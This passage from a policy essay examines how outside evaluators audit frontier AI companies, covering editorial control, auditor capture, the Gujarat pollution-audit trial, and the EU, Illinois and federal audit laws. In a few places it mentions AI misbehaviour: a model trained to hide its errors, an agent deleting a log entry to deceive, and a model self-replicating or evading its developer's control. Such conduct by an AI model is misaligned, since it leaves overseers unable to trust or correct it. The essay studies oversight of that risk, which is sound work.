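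Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. In a letter to OpenAI's board, all three said they had acted within the limits of their jobs. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his description and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

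The letter was mainly about the safety risk that models' written reasoning will become too opaque for people to check. According to Mediafax, a research manager at OpenAI wrote in an internal note that he fully agreed with the letter's recommendations. The company also denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI (2026) had published a policy in January that protects employees' right to raise issues, including about AI safety. But this dispute is about permission to share sensitive material with an evaluator during ordinary work, which is different from a right to raise concerns.

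Outsiders can't settle who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the procedures allowed. Whoever is right, the effect on other employees may be much the same. Someone who isn't sure what they can tell an assessor, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over it, will probably say less. Thezvi notes that all three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so they were among the people an assessor would most want to talk to. A written list of what staff may share without asking would protect them even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

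### Who decides what is published?

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

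Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators already known to it decide what to publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models operate. OpenAI said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

The accounts of the negotiations come from anonymous sources, but other evidence makes them plausible. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI had a similar veto in METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's exception for new firms is awkward because the newest evaluators have the least bargaining power and the shortest public record. A new firm may make more mistakes, but the company could correct factual errors without the power to approve the whole report.

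Redaction is difficult even when everyone acts in good faith, because the same detail can be both a trade secret and evidence of a danger. Suppose an auditor finds that a particular reward in training taught a model to hide its errors. The company's competitors would like to know how that reward worked, but readers need the same information to judge the finding. If the company removes the description, the auditor can report only that something in training encouraged concealment.

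Evaluators have responded by negotiating for rights to describe information they can't publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would then know that Apollo had found a problem but would have to take its word for how serious it was.

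Transluce has similar rights, but its agreement bars it from publishing any results on internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, since an unreleased prototype did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations had missed deception in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete report, but it couldn't tell the public.

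These terms are still better than the summer's. After testing OpenAI's monitoring in July and August, METR and Redwood could publish only a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

Evaluators may also soften a report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their drafting and editing decisions. Their admission is the clearest evidence so far that an evaluator who takes no fee can still feel pressure to be agreeable.

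### What evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. It is voluntary, so it can't stop a developer from offering worse terms. It is mainly useful as a common checklist. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under, which readers could then compare with another evaluator's.

The forum's open letter of 18 September applies to embedded evaluators. By October it had more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton. They call for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. As AFP reports, they also set three minimum conditions for independence:

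- No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with these companies.
- No payment or other reward should depend on what the evaluator finds.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems to break the second condition. Anthropic announced Faculty's role on the day the letter appeared, so it can't have ignored the letter when it chose Faculty, but the conflict remains. METR and Transluce seem to meet all three conditions.

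The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. This may be too lenient, because the developer can reward a favourable report by hiring the evaluator again. Evidence from India suggests that this incentive can be enough to corrupt an audit.

### The trial in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

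They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

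The researchers also had plants under the old system independently measured to check how honest the auditors' reports were. Auditors had reported that about 7% of these plants exceeded the particulate limit, but about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Plants evidently cut emissions when they expected the regulator to receive accurate readings.

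Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned to, which could no longer drop them for an unwelcome result. The old system therefore failed for reasons beyond attracting dishonest people.

The trial introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Paying auditors from a pool, for example, might have achieved little if plants could still choose them. Even so, a randomised trial with independent measurements is much stronger evidence than the AI industry has about any of its own rules. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

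*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a second experiment by the same researchers, found that inspecting plants more often had little effect on pollution. Government inspectors were already using their judgment to visit the plants they suspected most, and many of the extra visits went to less serious offenders. Assigning auditors at random makes sense, but they should be free to decide where to look once they arrive.

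### What happens to examiners who stay

Bank supervisors of the kind Amodei compared to embedded evaluators have a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, asked David Beim of Columbia University to find out why its supervision had failed. One person told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), based on interviews with New York Fed staff, describes examiners who were reluctant to contradict the banks or their own superiors, and who sought consensus for so long that their findings became weaker.

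Capture means that a supervisor comes to serve the interests of the company it supervises, and it can happen without bribery. Examiners who rely on a bank's staff for information every day have good reasons to stay friendly with them, and may gradually come to see problems as the bank does. Interviews after a disaster are weak evidence of how common this is, since people are looking for an explanation. But embedded evaluators will face the same pressures, and Anthropic's plan to treat METR's team like colleagues may increase those pressures while also giving the team better information.

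Close supervision can also work. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used records of how supervisors spent their time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district received more attention than similar banks in districts with bigger ones. The banks that received more attention made safer loans, but didn't grow more slowly or earn less. Capture evidently doesn't cancel all the benefits of supervision, at least when the supervisor has legal authority.

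Washington Mutual, which collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, is a well-documented case of regulatory capture. A US Senate subcommittee investigated the collapse in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The bank's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. Examiners identified more than 500 serious problems at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the office did not force the bank to correct them. The office also refused to give a second regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, access to the bank's data.

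The examiners had done their job reasonably well, but the office they reported to failed. An AI auditor could fail in the same way if its embedded team reported a danger and the organisation decided not to pursue it.

Dependence on a single client's fees is also a concern for AI evaluators. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal fees from five frontier developers would lose 20% of it if one of them left, which is more than Washington Mutual's share of its regulator's revenue.

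### What could work with so few auditors?

Gujarat had enough environmental auditors to assign them by lottery, but frontier AI has only a handful of evaluators, and they have different specialties. A lottery might assign SecureBio to examine training rewards and Apollo to assess the risk of biological weapons. An outside body could instead choose from the evaluators qualified for each job, so the developer still wouldn't choose its own auditor.

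Paying auditors from a pool is easier to copy, because it works with any number of auditors. Anthropic already says it wants pooled payment in the long term. The pool should pay for a fixed period and cover the evaluator's costs even if the developer ends the visit early. But it would do little for METR, which doesn't take the companies' money. METR instead needs a guarantee that it can return after an unfavourable report.

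Repeat checks also suit AI audits well, and they need fewer people than a second full audit. Suppose an auditor's report depends on 200 findings from logs and transcripts, and 10 of them are wrong. If a second team repeats 20 findings chosen at random, it has about a 66% chance of catching at least one error. An auditor who expects this has good reason to be careful, as the Gujarat auditors did. The second team would need access to the same records, so the developer would have to agree to that access before the audit began.

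However, the engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. An AI auditor can also check facts, such as whether an agent deleted a log entry, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Paying auditors more when a second team agrees with them could therefore teach them to avoid difficult judgments. It is better to use repeat checks for facts, and to publish disagreements about interpretation without penalizing the auditors.

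Rotating examiners is the usual way to keep them from becoming too friendly with a company, but it makes trade secrets harder to protect. Suppose four developers each have an embedded team of six examiners. If the teams swap companies every year, 24 people are enough, but each team arrives at a competitor knowing the last company's secrets. If everyone had to wait a year between postings, the field would need 48 people. METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff.

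The developers have begun to set rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they examined would restrict the field much less than that ban. Evaluators could adopt one now without reducing the number of audits they can do, because it limits only the move from auditor to employee. American law already requires senior bank examiners to wait a year after leaving their job before they can work for a bank they supervised.

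## Who can require an audit, and what can they demand?

Outside evaluators have so far worked inside AI companies only because the companies invited them. Whether anyone could require an audit depends on what a company has promised and where it does business.

- A company that makes a voluntary promise agrees to admit auditors, but it can change its mind.
- A company with a duty to disclose must publish how far outsiders took part in testing its models. It can lawfully answer that nobody did.
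- A company with a duty to be audited must hire an auditor whether it wants one or not.
- A public authority with a power to inspect can demand access itself, though it may choose never to do so.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate

The European Commission has the strongest power to inspect. This power comes from Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the developer has supplied isn't enough to tell. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

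Article 92 is vague about access, mentioning APIs (the interfaces through which software queries a model), source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so the company can't use them to follow the investigation.

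The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and the developer doesn't choose them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Most experienced evaluators have such contracts, so a strict reading could rule out many of the best-qualified people.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market while it investigates.

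Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's rules on access give the Commission an express right to enter a developer's premises, which it has for very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. With employee-level access, evaluators could do most of an audit from Brussels, but they couldn't visit the developer unannounced. The list of what evaluators can access covers the model and its infrastructure but doesn't mention interviewing staff.

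### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The commitment to use them comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

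Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code also lists self-replication among the abilities that can contribute to systemic risk. No other instrument discussed here mentions both of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues singled out.

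The Code has two exceptions, and both could considerably weaken its requirement for outside evaluation. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, but it has to judge this before any outsider has tested the new model. A signatory is also excused if it searches early for qualified evaluators (the Code's example is a public call lasting 20 business days) and can't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

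The Code also leaves open what counts as "appropriate" access, the gap that the Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues are meant to fill.

### Illinois requires an audit, California and New York require disclosure

Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, in July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

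The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each year, starting in 2028, an independent auditor would check whether the company had complied.

The Illinois bill allows a developer to protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. It does not give the auditor a right to work on site. An auditor could therefore be on site without being able to use the company's internal systems.

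California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover much the same companies. Both require developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also disclose the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state requires an audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it.

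The usefulness of a disclosure law depends on its definitions. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

Two other Californian bills dealt with auditing but would not have required developers to undergo an audit. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. Virginia's new law, SB 384, requires officials to study whether independent verification would work, according to DLA Piper (2026).

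### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large developers to undergo an audit closely modelled on the one in Illinois, and very large developers to undergo a second, much tougher audit as well.

| | Illinois SB 315 (engrossed) | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
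| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers developers with | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | A model above the same computing threshold; over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | The same, but revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent |
| Auditor | A competent third party the developer hires; neither may have a financial interest in the other | The same | A verifier that the developer hires from those with a federal licence |
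| Question | Did the developer comply with the rules on frameworks and transparency? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
| What the developer must open | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
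| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same | The same, and officials can read the full version |

Suppose a company's framework promises one week of self-replication tests with a basic scaffold, and the company runs them. An auditor checking compliance has to report that the company kept its promise, but a licensed verifier could report that such tests would probably miss a model's ability to self-replicate.

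To stop companies from promising too little, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

The bill would also solve some of the problems evaluators have had under their contracts. A licensed verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over the wording first. The report would have to describe any material limit on the verifier's access. If an official thought a redaction went too far, the Commerce Department could read the original and decide. The department could order an extra assessment after a serious incident, and loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

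A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Each developer would still choose its own verifier, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. People harmed by a catastrophe generally couldn't sue the verifier unless it committed wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary, because a small nonprofit could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster. It also makes government supervision of licences more important, since hardly anyone else could hold a careless verifier to account.

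The maximum penalties vary widely. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. The EU could fine a company of that size up to $600 million.

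The bill would also stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the yearly federal audit would be due by December 2027, shortly before the Illinois one. But if Congress overrode the state laws and later weakened the federal duty, developers might face no audit.

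Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a full House vote was possible in December. Obernolte also called the process "frustratingly slow".

### Voluntary agreements with governments

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord, including that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

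The Accord is voluntary. An outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets no testing method and creates no common auditor. The risks listed in the Accord include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The quoted commitments don't mention persuasion, self-replication or what an auditor may see.

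The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and for the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (December 2026). The government's new Super Intelligence Force may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), which would give the companies under audit a say in what counts as a good audit.

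A voluntary promise can still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that commitments like the Accord can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If an unaudited model caused serious harm, a lawyer could point out that six leading companies had promised outside audits.

The American government also tests models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the center early access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). These agreements are voluntary too, and no statute establishes the center, so a later administration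 could close it.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but it has no legal power to demand a model, enter a company or question its staff, so it relies on developers' cooperation. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

### What would each one secure?

| Instrument | Kind of commitment | On-site access? | Tests for self-replication? | Tests for persuasion? |
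| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Power to inspect | Employee-level access, but no express right to enter | If the Commission chooses | If the Commission chooses |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with the Act | No | Probably, under loss of control, with exceptions | Yes, under harmful manipulation, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to be audited, from 2028 | Only as a restriction the developer imposes | Only if the developer's framework promises them | Not among the listed risks |
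| FRONTIER Act | Proposed duty to be audited | Access to staff and systems, but not necessarily on site | A licensed verifier could call for them | Not among the listed risks |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Duty to disclose | No | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Proposed rules for certifiers and auditors | No | No | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
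| Agreements with the American center | Voluntary promise | No right to it | By agreement | By agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary cooperation | No right to it | By agreement | By agreement |

Self-replication fits the American definition of catastrophic risk fairly well, because both the Illinois bill and the FRONTIER Act include a model "evading the control" of its developer. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Persuasion fits badly, because a model that changed millions of votes would not count, although one that defrauded people of $1 billion without human oversight might, since the definitions include theft by false pretence.

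### Should audits be mandatory?

Part of the case for a legal duty is that OpenAI has so far granted less than the employee-like access Altman promised. A law would set a minimum level of access for every covered company, including any that had promised nothing. It would also strengthen evaluators' bargaining position, because a developer that refused them reasonable access would be breaking the law.

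Cost looks like the weakest of the critics' objections to the current proposals. Brundage and colleagues estimate that moderate assurance would cost at least $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the act covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone. Delay and staff time may cost developers more than the auditor's fee. Duplicate audits would add to the burden, though the Illinois bill would let a company comply through an equivalent federal audit.

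A better objection is that audit standards are immature. The Illinois bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work that found no clearly defined standard for an effective AI audit. An official certificate based on weak tests could be worse than none, because people would trust it. To address this, Fathom proposes licensing competing verifiers and letting them improve their methods, without writing any one method into law.

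How much this objection matters depends on what the auditor has to decide. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the records and let the right person approve a release is fairly ordinary auditing, and a law could reasonably require it now. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough is much harder. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to calculate either. The verifier's reports would still be useful for the weaknesses they described, but relying heavily on their overall verdict would be a mistake.

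Any audit mandate faces a shortage of auditors, and lawmakers have dealt with it differently. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government first licensed one with room for another client. Illinois has a fixed date, which gives firms a reason to train auditors before 2028, but if too few exist by then, developers will hire whoever meets the formal requirements. The FRONTIER Act would also have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report each year on how many licensed verifiers there are, how much work they can take on and how independent they are. Illinois could commission a similar report in 2027, in time to postpone the first audits or limit their scope.
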